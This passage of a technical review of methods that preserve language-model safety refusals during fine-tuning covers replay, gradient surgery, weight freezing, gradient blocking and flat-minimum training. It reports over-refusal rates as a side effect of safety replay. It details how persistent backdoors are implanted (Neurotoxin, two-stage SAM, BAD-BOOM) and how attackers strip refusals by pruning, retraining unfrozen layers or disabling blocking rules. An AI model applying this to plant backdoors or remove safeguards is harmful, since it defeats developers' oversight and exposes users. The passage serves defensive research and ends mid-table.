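Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) compared two kinds of replay in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on code completion, German news summarization and science questions, one after another. They added the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples. Of the safety examples, 350 were harmful requests and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious. In one version, the model learned from written answers, which refused the harmful requests and helped with the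 others. In the other, it learned to match the original model's scores for each possible next word. The table gives averages over three orders of the tasks. XSTest and OR-Bench-hard consist of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests (XSTest) | Refused harmless requests (OR-Bench-hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
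| Mistral | None | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral | Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral | With written answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral | With matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral | With both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama | None | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama | Tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama | With written answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama | With matching | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
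| Llama | With both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Written answers made both models safer than they had been originally, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard. Matching mostly preserved a model's original behaviour, which works well for a model that starts out safe and badly for one like Mistral, which complied with half of the harmful requests from the beginning. Scores on the three tasks were similar under all these methods, so a developer who tested only those tasks would not notice the extra refusals. In two further Mistral runs with both kinds of replay, an equal mix of harmful and harmless safety examples reduced refusals on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 percentage points, while compliance with harmful requests rose by 1 to 6 points.

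Replaying harmless data alone was enough to preserve Cui and colleagues' backdoor. Refusals would survive in the same way only if their gradient aligned with that of ordinary tasks. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this alignment and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 between the gradient of a harmless customer dataset and that of the safety examples. This is so close to zero that there is little reason to expect ordinary data to reinforce refusals.

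The choice of harmless data still matters. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of a small Llama model on 100 Alpaca examples, then rated how harmful its responses to harmful requests were on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.11 to 1.76 with randomly chosen examples, and to 3.70 with examples chosen by a published method that uses their gradients. Someone who checked only the topic of the data could easily miss the difference between the two sets of examples.

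### Gradient surgery

When the customer's data contain harmful examples, the conflict becomes measurable. Yi and colleagues found that the cosine similarity fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful, to −0.09 at half, and to −0.16 when all of them were. Their defence, SafeGrad, checks for a conflict at every training step. If G_task·G_safe is negative, it replaces the task gradient with

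G_task − (G_task·G_safe / ‖G_safe‖²) G_safe

SafeGrad removes the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient, a kind of correction known as gradient surgery. For example, if the safety gradient G_safe is (1, 0) and the task gradient G_task is (−0.5, 2), the corrected task gradient is (0, 2). The model still learns the task through the second weight, but the task no longer pushes the first weight in the direction that weakens refusals. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient, as in replay.

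The group tested SafeGrad on Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, with 1,000 film reviews and harmful examples in varying proportions. With 5% harmful data, mixing in safety examples worked as well as SafeGrad, and both left about 3% of responses to harmful requests unsafe. With 25% harmful data, where the conflict was greater, the share of unsafe responses was 53.8% after plain fine-tuning, 37.5% with mixing and 4.2% with SafeGrad. Accuracy on film reviews was about 94% in all three cases.

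Part of this gain came from SafeGrad training the model to match the original model's probabilities on the safety examples, rather than from the surgery. With ten safety examples, 4.6% of responses were unsafe when the model was trained this way, compared with 31.5% when it was trained on fixed refusals. The full method used nearly four times as much memory and computing time as plain fine-tuning. Yi and colleagues measured harmful responses and task accuracy but not refusals of harmless requests, which were replay's biggest drawback in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments.

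*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports more frequent conflict, with task and safety gradients opposing each other in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. This is compatible with an average similarity near zero, since positive and negative values can cancel out. When the gradients conflict, NeuronGuard corrects one of the two at random so that it doesn't always favour the same goal, whereas SafeGrad always corrects the task gradient.

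A related approach limits updates to directions that should leave refusals intact. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that safety gradients occupy only a few directions, and that a single example is enough to estimate the most important one. They remove the parts of each update that conflict with these directions, and report that this recovers nearly all of the original safety, even under adversarial fine-tuning. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses a filter that keeps updates from changing the model's safe answers to harmful prompts. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmfulness score of 3.6% with this filter, compared with 14.4% with the best earlier method. Accuracy was also slightly higher with the filter.

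These methods work best if the directions that matter for safety are separate from those that a customer's task needs. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five Llama and Qwen models and found no such separation. The directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour. This is consistent with the finding that safety gradients occupy few directions, because ordinary learning may use those same directions. Blocking them could therefore also block some of what the customer wants the model to learn, and the good results so far may depend on easy tasks such as sorting film reviews.

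A developer can also reduce the damage by keeping d small, which doesn't require identifying any directions. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss after harmless fine-tuning. The rate of unsafe responses was initially 16%, and they lowered it by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

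All of these defences act during fine-tuning, so someone who has downloaded the weights can leave them out. To protect an open-weight model, a developer would have to train it before release so that its refusals are compatible with later fine-tuning, as Zhan and colleagues did with their backdoors. That might reduce accidental erosion, but it can't make refusals compatible with tampering, because training that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request makes it less likely to refuse that request.

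### From one step to thousands

The expansion is accurate only near the starting point, and fine-tuning can go far beyond it. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned for 3,000 steps. If all of them pointed in the same direction, the slope term would be 3,000 times as large as for one step and the curvature term 9 million times as large, so the curvature term can decide the outcome even if it is negligible at first. In practice, the steps also change direction, and G and H change during training. Zhan and colleagues therefore treat compatibility as a local measurement that does not predict the whole course of training.

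In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, the effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on the starting point. When Llama learned to answer science questions as its first task, its compliance with harmful requests rose by about 5 percentage points. When it learned the same task last, compliance rose by 13 or 22 points, depending on the order of the two earlier tasks. A gradient measured at release could not have predicted all three results, because the task and its data were the same each time.

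Springer and colleagues offer a theory of how such damage can build up. They assume that the model starts at a minimum of the refusal loss, that this loss curves sharply in only a few directions, and that the task gradient initially does not push the weights in those directions. But the task loss is also curved, so its gradient changes as the weights move and may begin to push them in those directions. The distance moved in those directions then grows with the square of training time. The refusal loss rises with the square of that distance, and therefore with the fourth power of training time.

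The two-weight model can illustrate this if only the first weight, which has a curvature of 100, affects the behaviour. Training at first moves only the second weight, at a speed of 1. The first weight then starts to move at a speed equal to the distance the second has covered. After time t, the first weight has moved by about t²/2, and the behaviour loss has risen by ½ × 100 × (t²/2)² = 12.5t⁴. The rise is only about 0.001 at t = 0.1, so a developer who stopped checking then would have seen almost no damage, but it reaches 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.32 at t = 0.4.

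A defence that avoids a fixed set of directions, chosen before training, may therefore protect refusals only for a while. SafeGrad is less vulnerable to this because it recalculates the safety gradient at every step, but its correction removes only the slope term. Near a minimum of the refusal loss, the safety gradient is close to zero and gives little information about where the curvature is high.

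Springer and colleagues say the degradation is inevitable under their conditions, but they did not measure whether real models meet the crucial one, that the task gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. Calculating this for a large model still takes too much compute. Their data also include exceptions. Their Llama model had a harmfulness score of 1.11 before LoRA fine-tuning and 1.10 after fine-tuning on either dialogue summaries or mathematics problems.

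They tested an approximation of the curvature term, calculated from the curvature at release and the weight changes after fine-tuning. When they trained all the weights, the term was clearly higher for most of the datasets that did the most damage than for the harmless ones. It was not clearly higher for the 100 Alpaca examples picked by their gradients, even though these had raised Llama's harmfulness score to 3.70. With LoRA, the term had no clear relation to harmfulness. They suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make curvature measured at release a poor predictor of what happens later.

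## Does storing a behaviour in rarely updated weights protect it?

It can, as long as later training leaves those weights alone. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) showed this for federated learning, in which many devices train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a few devices, such as phones. Each device trains it on its own data and returns the change in the weights, and the server averages these changes into the shared model. Someone who controls a device can return a change that implants a backdoor, but once that device stops taking part, training on everyone else's data usually erases the backdoor quickly.

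### How Neurotoxin works

A gradient has one coordinate per weight, and a small number of coordinates usually account for most of its length. Suppose a gradient has 100 coordinates, one equal to 10 and the others equal to 0.3. The large coordinate then contributes about 92% of the squared length. Ordinary training would move the corresponding weight a lot and the other 99 weights very little, so a backdoor stored only in those 99 should last longer.

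The attacker can't see future gradients, but the previous round's gradient predicts the next one well. Neurotoxin, a one-line change to an existing attack, finds the k% of coordinates that are largest in that gradient and sets them to zero in every update that trains the backdoor. This projection keeps only the part of the update that lies in the rarely used coordinates.

Zhang and colleagues measured durability by lifespan, which they define as

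l = max{t : α(θ_t) > κ}

Here t counts the rounds since the attacker left, α(θ_t) is the share of trigger inputs on which the backdoor still works, and κ is a threshold, set at 50%. In a small model that predicted the next word in Reddit comments, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. With Neurotoxin, the rate stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Across ten language and image tasks, Neurotoxin usually extended lifespan by a factor of two to five. The gain was largest for triggers made of common words, because ordinary training often updates the weights that process them.

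The method worked only when k was small, around 1%. Blocking more coordinates made the backdoor too hard to learn, which reduced durability more than the extra protection increased it. Even at 1%, the gain may not come only from storing the backdoor in rarely updated weights. In an image model, Zhang and colleagues found that the backdoor loss also had lower curvature with Neurotoxin than without it, and they did not separate the two effects.

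A test with random noise gives clearer evidence that the choice of weights matters. When the server added a little noise to all the weights in each round, an ordinary backdoor lasted 13 rounds instead of 17, and a Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 41 instead of 70. Noise affects every weight equally, so it removed part of the protection that the rarely updated weights had offered.

Neurotoxin was also tested in conditions that favoured it more than language model fine-tuning would. Training continued on the same task with similar data, so one round's gradient predicted the next round's well. The method also relies on each weight's step being proportional to its gradient. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so a weight with small but consistent gradients can move as far as one with large gradients.

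### How separate are the weights behind refusals?

Most researchers who work on safeguards have looked for the weights that refusals already depend on and tried to stop fine-tuning from changing them, rather than moving refusals into rarely updated weights. This would have few drawbacks if the weights behind refusals were few and had little to do with the model's other abilities.

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found some support for both conditions in Llama-2-chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They scored each weight w twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions. The score, |w · ∂L/∂w|, is a first-order estimate of how much the loss L would change if the weight were set to zero. They then selected the weights that scored high for refusals but not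 for ordinary answers.

Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero in this way raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 90%. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Sparing the shared weights was essential to this, because accuracy fell to about 35% when the group removed the weights with the highest refusal scores regardless of their other uses. The group also tried removing directions within each weight matrix instead of individual weights, and removing about 2.5% of the directions was enough to break refusals.

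Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They split the total weight change from safety training into directions, ranked by how much of the change each one accounted for. They then fine-tuned the safe model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers and checked how much the new weight changes lay along those directions. If safety had its own directions, fine-tuning on harmful answers should have changed the weights along the top-ranked ones more than fine-tuning on mathematics did.

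Both kinds of training spread their changes almost evenly across the directions, so a quarter of the directions held about a quarter of the change's squared length. Changes along the top-ranked directions did affect behaviour more than equally large changes along random ones, but this was true for mathematics as well as for harmful answers. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model learns effectively along these directions, whatever it is learning.

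They also tried to clean a model fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers by removing part of the change that fine-tuning had made. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuning on the mixture raised mathematics accuracy from 74% to 81% and average harmfulness, on a scale of 1 to 5, from 1.30 to 1.96. Projecting onto half of the directions reduced accuracy to 75% and harmfulness to 1.60. The projection therefore removed most of the gain in mathematics but only about half of the added harmfulness.

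A comparison of the main directions of each change was even less encouraging. In models with standard safety training, the changes from mathematics and from harmful answers overlapped more with each other than either did with the change from safety training. In models that the group had fine-tuned only on safe answers, the changes from mathematics and from safety training overlapped most.

These results are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues, who identified weights that a finished model needs in order to refuse. Ponkshe and colleagues instead studied the directions in which a model changes when it learns something new. A model can depend on a small set of weights to refuse and still have many ways to learn to comply later. If so, protecting those weights won't be enough to preserve refusal.

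### What happens when those weights are frozen?

Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless Alpaca examples while freezing the weights with the highest refusal scores. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
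| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped noticeably only against fine-tuning on ten examples, and even then freezing had to cover about half of the weights to make much difference. With 100 examples, freezing two thirds of the model barely changed the outcome. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways that bypass the original refusal mechanism.

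In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation with harmful data. They first removed refusals from six models by LoRA fine-tuning on up to 100 harmful examples. To locate the damage, they gave the original and the damaged model the same prompt, then copied the original model's activations at one layer into the damaged model. Copying from an early layer had little effect, but from a certain depth onwards the damaged model refused again. That suggested freezing every layer up to that depth as a defence, so that the attacker could train only the rest.

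With 100 harmful examples, the defence failed on all six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the group froze 18 of the 32 layers, and refusals still fell from 92–96% to at most 1%. When the group repeated the copying test on the newly damaged model, the depth at which refusals returned had moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28, so the attack had done the same damage in a different place. Freezing layers that an earlier study had identified as important for safety did no better. That study had tested its defence on backdoor data and ordinary instructions, not against someone who knew which layers were frozen.

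Freezing did make the responses somewhat less harmful. In the largest OLMo model, an automatic judge rated 89% to 95% of responses unsafe after the unrestricted attack, but 23% to 63% when the layers were frozen. Many of the safe responses contained no standard refusal, but often included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the model gave almost none of this benefit, so the choice of layers mattered.

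The defence also worked when there were few harmful examples. In Llama, it worked with ten but failed with 25. When harmful examples made up 5% of a customer's 100 training examples, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned the customer's task. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. A provider of hosted fine-tuning could therefore use freezing to protect customers whose data accidentally contain a few harmful examples, but a customer who wants to remove refusals can include more.

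Providers can also use a softer form of freezing. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of weight i before fine-tuning, Fᵢ estimates how important the weight is to the earlier behaviour, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Important weights can still move, but the task has to benefit enough to outweigh the cost. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested EWC and several other methods designed to stop models from forgetting earlier skills. As a group, these methods preserved safety after fine-tuning on both harmless and contaminated data in three models. The best of them was DER, which replays stored examples, and it remained effective even when a large share of the data was harmful. This agrees with the earlier results on replay: reminding a model of its refusals seems to work better than guarding the weights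 that produce them.

Lee and colleagues' experiment favours the defender, because the attacker must obey a restriction that anyone with the weights could ignore, yet the attacker still succeeds with 100 examples. Neurotoxin's idea would not stop an attacker who has the weights either. Even if a developer managed to store refusals in weights that ordinary tasks rarely update, the attacker could train those weights.

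### Can ordinary fine-tuning drift into the sensitive weights?

When no attacker is involved, a developer might hope that fine-tuning on an unrelated task will miss the sensitive directions by chance. Springer and colleagues calculated that if fine-tuning moved the weights of a model in a random direction, then on average a fraction d/n of the move's squared length would lie in the sensitive directions, where n is the number of weights and d is the number of sensitive directions. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is about one part in 8 million, which is far too little to matter.

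Real fine-tuning follows a task gradient that can turn towards the sensitive directions, as in the earlier two-weight example. If g is the task gradient at release and ∇g is the curvature matrix of the task loss, then after a short training time t the weights have moved by about

−t g + (t²/2) ∇g g

The first term gives a straight path away from the starting point, and the second bends that path. Even if g is at right angles to every sensitive direction, ∇g g may not be.

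Springer and colleagues call the situation in which this must happen the Alignment Instability Condition. They describe sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix F, which under their assumptions equals the curvature matrix of the refusal loss at release. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on measure the curvature along its main directions, from the largest to the smallest. P is the operation that keeps only the part of a move lying in the d most sensitive directions. The condition has three parts:

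1. Sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. Each of the top d eigenvalues is at least λ, and all the others together add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. The task gradient initially almost misses these directions: ‖P g‖ ≤ ε.
3. The bend points into them: ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ, where γ is some positive number.

If all three conditions hold, then early in training the curvature-weighted movement into the sensitive directions is at least about (γ/2)t² − εt. This lower bound becomes positive once t exceeds 2ε/γ, and squaring it gives the fourth-power growth of the refusal loss described earlier.

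Checking only the first step would therefore be misleading, because it measures ε but not γ. A provider could prevent this particular drift by removing the d directions from every step, but the proof treats those directions as nearly fixed, and they may change over longer training.

The experiments support the first part of the condition. Springer and colleagues estimated F separately for each block of weights, using 100 safe answers, and found that every block had a few eigenvalues much larger than the rest. The third part has not yet been measured.

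Their results also show that it is hard to predict from the task alone how much fine-tuning will damage a model's safety. Training all the weights on 100 randomly chosen school mathematics problems raised a small Qwen model's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42, while the same kind of training raised a small Llama model's score only from 1.11 to 1.38.

Guo and colleagues found evidence that the set of sensitive weights changes during fine-tuning, so a map of them made at release would go out of date. They, too, measured curvature with a Fisher matrix. Safety training had reduced the curvature of the refusal loss about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, curvature fell further in the middle layers but rose by a factor of 11.2 in part of the last layer. In a comparable model trained on science questions, it rose there by a factor of only about 1.2.

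Guo and colleagues built their matrix from the gradients of refusal answers, and these gradients grow when refusals become less likely. Part of the increase in the last layer may therefore be a result of the lost refusals, not their cause. That can't explain the whole pattern, because the same effect should also have raised the values in the middle layers. The group also copied activations between the models and found that the last layer had the most influence on whether the model refused or complied.

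The two groups got different results on how much the choice of harmless data matters. Guo and colleagues compared three sets of examples: those whose gradients conflicted most with safety, those whose gradients conflicted least, and a random set. All three did similar damage. Springer and colleagues found that, in their Llama model, examples selected by gradient did much more damage than random ones. The groups used different models and safety training, so either result may hold only for the model and training it was tested on.

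There is little reason to expect that a later task will leave the important weights unchanged when refusals are trained in the usual way. Ponkshe and colleagues found that new tasks change the directions used by safety training about as much as any others, and Guo and colleagues found that the most sensitive weights can shift after 100 examples. A developer could try to train refusals into weights that many different tasks rarely update. Neurotoxin's results suggest that this might slow the accidental loss of refusals, but its tests only covered backdoors under further training on the same task, in language models with at most about 120 million weights.

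### Can a model block harmful gradients?

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence intended to work regardless of where refusals are stored. It is meant to stop harmful examples from producing any gradient in the trainable layers, so that they change no weights there.

They insert two extra layers after the model's last main layer. The first takes the activations h for each word fragment and rescales them:

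y = (h W hᵀ) h

The developer calculates the matrix W from harmful examples. W measures how far h extends in directions nearly absent from those examples, so h W is close to zero for them. Every term in this layer's gradient contains h W or its transpose, so the gradient for these examples is also nearly zero. The second layer then undoes the rescaling. If the first layer multiplied h by a number s, then y W yᵀ equals s³, and dividing y by the cube root of that gives h back, so the model answers as it did before. On 2,000 everyday questions, its accuracy was exactly the same with and without the extra layers.

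However, two layers that together leave h unchanged also leave its gradient unchanged, except where s is exactly zero. The steep slope of the second layer cancels the shallow slope of the first. The blocking in the experiments comes from an explicit rule that uses the same matrix. For each example, the software calculates

r(h) = ‖h W‖ / ‖h‖

and sets the gradient to zero if r(h) is no larger than a threshold. The developer fixes this threshold before release, high enough to block every harmful example in its collection.

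Huang and colleagues tested the defence on two models by fine-tuning their last five main layers on harmful examples from three datasets. The last column gives the share of harmless examples whose gradients could still pass.

| Model | Harmful dataset | Attack success before | After, no defence | After, with blocking | Harmless examples that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 100% |
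| Qwen3-14B | HarmBench | 5% | 29% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 4% | 37% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 3.5% | 69% |

The attack success rates did not change because the developer's collection included all the attacker's training examples, so the rule blocked every one of them. With no gradients, the trained layers could not change, so the model's behaviour could not either. The experiment confirms that the rule works on the examples used to set it, but does not test it against an attacker who uses different data. The group also did not train the output layer, which turns the final activations into words. This layer comes after the blocking layers, so it would receive gradients as usual if an attacker trained it.

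Huang and colleagues say the main threat to the defence is harmful examples that the developer's collection does not cover. These still produce gradients, and as the model learns from them, its activations shift until the rule no longer detects the examples it used to block. Even a change in the data's format can make the blocking ineffective.

A high learning rate can do the same. The group continued training Qwen3-14B on data unlike the data used to set the threshold. At a learning rate of 0.00001, little changed. At 0.00004, the rule still blocked all the harmful examples in the reference set, but the share of harmless examples that passed fell from 79% to 59%. At 0.0003, it blocked none of the harmful ones. An attacker who chooses the learning rate could therefore try to disable the rule before starting the real attack.

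A larger collection of harmful examples would cover more attacks, but it leaves fewer directions that none of the examples use. An exact solution for W existed for only 13 to 91 examples, depending on the model and dataset. With an approximate solution and a threshold that blocked 95% of the harmful examples, all harmless examples passed when the collection held about 200 harmful ones, but only a little over 60% passed when it held 500.

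All these results assume that the attacker cannot delete, bypass or replace the extra layers. Huang and colleagues limit their claims to partly open models, in which the provider protects these layers, for example by encrypting them or merging them with neighbouring layers. They made only a preliminary attempt at merging. In a fully open model, an attacker can recover the original model by removing both layers, because together they do not change its answers. The attacker can also train the model with software that ignores the rule. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider can enforce the rule, but it could get nearly the same effect by leaving the same examples out of the customer's dataset.

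## Does insensitivity to small weight changes protect a behaviour?

A developer who can't stop later training from changing the weights behind a refusal can try to make the refusal less sensitive to those changes. Researchers call a minimum of a loss flat if the loss stays low around it, and sharp if the loss rises steeply nearby. A behaviour at a flat minimum should therefore survive more training, if the loss is flat in the directions that training moves the weights.

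### Sharpness-aware minimization

Ordinary training looks only at the loss at the current weights, so it may end in a sharp minimum even if an equally deep flat one exists. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed SAM to find the flat ones. Their aim was better performance on new data, not persistence. SAM looks for the weights θ that solve

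min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} L(θ + δ)

Here δ is a change to the weights and ρ is its maximum length. The inner part finds the point with the highest loss within distance ρ of the current weights, and the outer part lowers the loss at that point. In the earlier two-weight example, the curvatures were 100 and 1. With those curvatures and a ρ of 0.1, the highest nearby loss is 0.5 at a sharp minimum and 0.005 at a flat one, so SAM favours the flat one.

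Finding the exact worst point would take too long. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, set out the usual shortcut, which treats the loss as a straight slope over the short distance ρ. The worst change then points straight uphill:

δ* = ρ G / ‖G‖

where G is the gradient at θ. Each training step goes uphill by δ*, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This takes two gradient calculations instead of one. To a first approximation, SAM minimizes L(θ) + ρ‖G‖, so it penalizes steep slopes as well as high losses.

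### Backdoors in flat regions

*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) uses SAM to make backdoors in image classifiers persist. Its method, Sequential Backdoor Learning, has two stages. The first trains the model with SAM on a mixture of ordinary images and images with the trigger, which should put the backdoor in a flat region. The second fine-tunes the model on ordinary images alone, in small steps, as a cautious user might do later. Most versions also add a method to limit forgetting, such as EWC.

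The group then acted as a cautious user and fine-tuned each model on more ordinary images. The table shows attack success afterwards for one backdoor in a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. In the last column, the user's fine-tuning also used SAM, which *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) had proposed for removing backdoors.

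| Training that implanted the backdoor | After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.005 | After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 | After fine-tuning with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 14.1% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| One stage with SAM | 28.6% | 3.1% | 99.99% |
| Two stages with EWC | 96.3% | 40.5% | 6.1% |
| Two stages with EWC and SAM | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SAM alone gave almost no protection from ordinary fine-tuning at the higher learning rate. The second stage helped more, and only the combination withstood all three treatments.

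To see what had happened between the start and end of fine-tuning, Pham and colleagues tested models on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ_start + t θ_end

For an ordinary backdoor, the loss on trigger images rose steadily along this line and attack success fell almost to zero, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. For a backdoor from the two-stage method, attack success stayed high along the whole line, so both ends lay in one region where the backdoor worked. A single line can't show how wide that region is in other directions.

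Another possible explanation, besides flatness, is that the user's fine-tuning moved the weights of the two-stage models less. Early in that fine-tuning, their gradients were much smaller than those of the other models. The user's images came from the same collection as the attacker's, so the second stage had already taught the model most of what it could learn from them. A developer of language models can't rely on such overlap, because customers fine-tune on tasks that the developer hasn't trained the model on.

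The protection was weaker on larger photographs from ImageNet. After fine-tuning at the higher learning rate, attack success was 76.5% with both stages and 10.5% for the ordinary backdoor. But removing the ordinary backdoor this way also cut that model's accuracy from 89.7% to 51.4%.

In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of backdoored language models by controlled amounts and measured the backdoor loss. They found that ordinary backdoors often sit in a narrow, sharp basin, and that even the modest weight changes from fine-tuning on a harmless task can push the model out of it.

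They argue that plain SAM doesn't widen this basin enough. SAM limits only the total length of δ and treats all weights alike, whereas a backdoor typically depends on a small and very sensitive part of the model. In a model with a billion weights, too little of the change then falls on that part. Their method, BAD-BOOM, allows larger changes to the sensitive weights, which it identifies by their Fisher information. For weight i, this is

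Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x; θ) / ∂θᵢ)²

where p(y | x; θ) is the probability that the model gives to answer y for input x. Fisher information measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to a small change in the weight. The ordinary gradient can miss this. If the slope is +3 on one example and −3 on another, the two cancel in the gradient, but their squares average 9. Fisher information can therefore reveal a sensitive weight even at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. The full Fisher matrix, which Springer and colleagues used in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, also has an entry for every pair of weights.

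SAM searches a sphere of radius ρ around the current weights. BAD-BOOM stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, which in its simplest form is

Σ δᵢ² / cᵢ ≤ ρ²

with a larger cᵢ for a weight with more Fisher information. Training then has to keep the backdoor loss low even after fairly large changes to the weights that matter most.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on three models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights, implanting either an insult or a refusal as the triggered response. They then fine-tuned the models on film reviews, school mathematics or general instructions, with no triggers in the data. Backdoors implanted with BAD-BOOM lasted better than those implanted with a standard optimizer or plain SAM, and the models remained about as useful. The models were small, and the implanted refusal was only a fixed response to a trigger, as in Cui and colleagues' experiments.

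### Whose loss is flat?

Other researchers have removed backdoors by moving models to flatter minima, which seems to contradict these results. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, replaced the usual training step with

θ_new = θ − η F⁻¹ ∇L

Multiplying by F⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher matrix, shortens the step in directions that strongly affect the model's answers and lengthens it in the others. The group applied this update only to an image classifier's last layer, using a small set of ordinary images. They measured sharpness as the largest curvature in any direction.

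| Treatment of the backdoored classifier | Largest curvature | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 573.8 | 100% | 93.0% |
| Ordinary steps, last layer only | 556.1 | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Ordinary steps, all layers | 4.4 | 4.9% | 85.9% |
| Natural-gradient steps, last layer only | 2.8 | 1.9% | 88.3% |

The backdoor disappeared whenever the curvature fell. Karim and colleagues conjecture that a model that learns both the ordinary task and the backdoor ends in a sharper minimum than one that learns the task alone. The later *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the same idea and adds an explicit penalty on curvature.

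The two results are compatible because the groups flattened different losses. Karim and colleagues calculated curvature on ordinary images, so their treatment flattened the clean loss, whereas Zhao and colleagues flattened the backdoor loss. A set of weights can lie in a flat region of one loss and a sharp region of the other. Pham and colleagues found this in their straight-line test of an ordinary backdoor, where the clean loss stayed level while the backdoor loss rose. Fine-tuning can then move the weights through the region where the clean loss is flat until the backdoor is gone, with little drop in accuracy.

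Pham and colleagues' experiments also directly test this explanation. Their first stage applied SAM to ordinary and trigger images together, which should have flattened both losses. Fine-tuning with SAM, which searches for flat regions of the clean loss, removed an ordinary backdoor, but a backdoor implanted with SAM still worked on 99.99% of trigger images. Searching for a flat clean loss seems to remove a backdoor only if the backdoor loss isn't flat in the same region.

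To protect refusals this way, a developer therefore has to flatten a loss that measures refusal. Flattening the loss on general tasks doesn't protect refusals and could even make them easier to lose, because a customer's training could then move the weights further without harming general ability.

### Flattening the loss of a safeguard

Fan and colleagues applied SAM to unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of only teaching it to refuse. Their objective adds a forget loss, which is low when the model no longer shows the unwanted knowledge, to a retain loss, which is low when its other abilities are intact. They applied SAM only to the forget loss. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on a few examples of the removed knowledge is trying to raise the forget loss, so SAM's uphill step simulates a small version of that attack.

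The group tested this on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, with multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. The basic unlearning method, NPO, trains the model away from answers that contain the dangerous knowledge. A second variant replaced SAM's worst-case weight changes during unlearning with random ones. The table shows accuracy, so lower is better for the defender.

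| Attacker's fine-tuning | NPO | NPO with random changes | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% |
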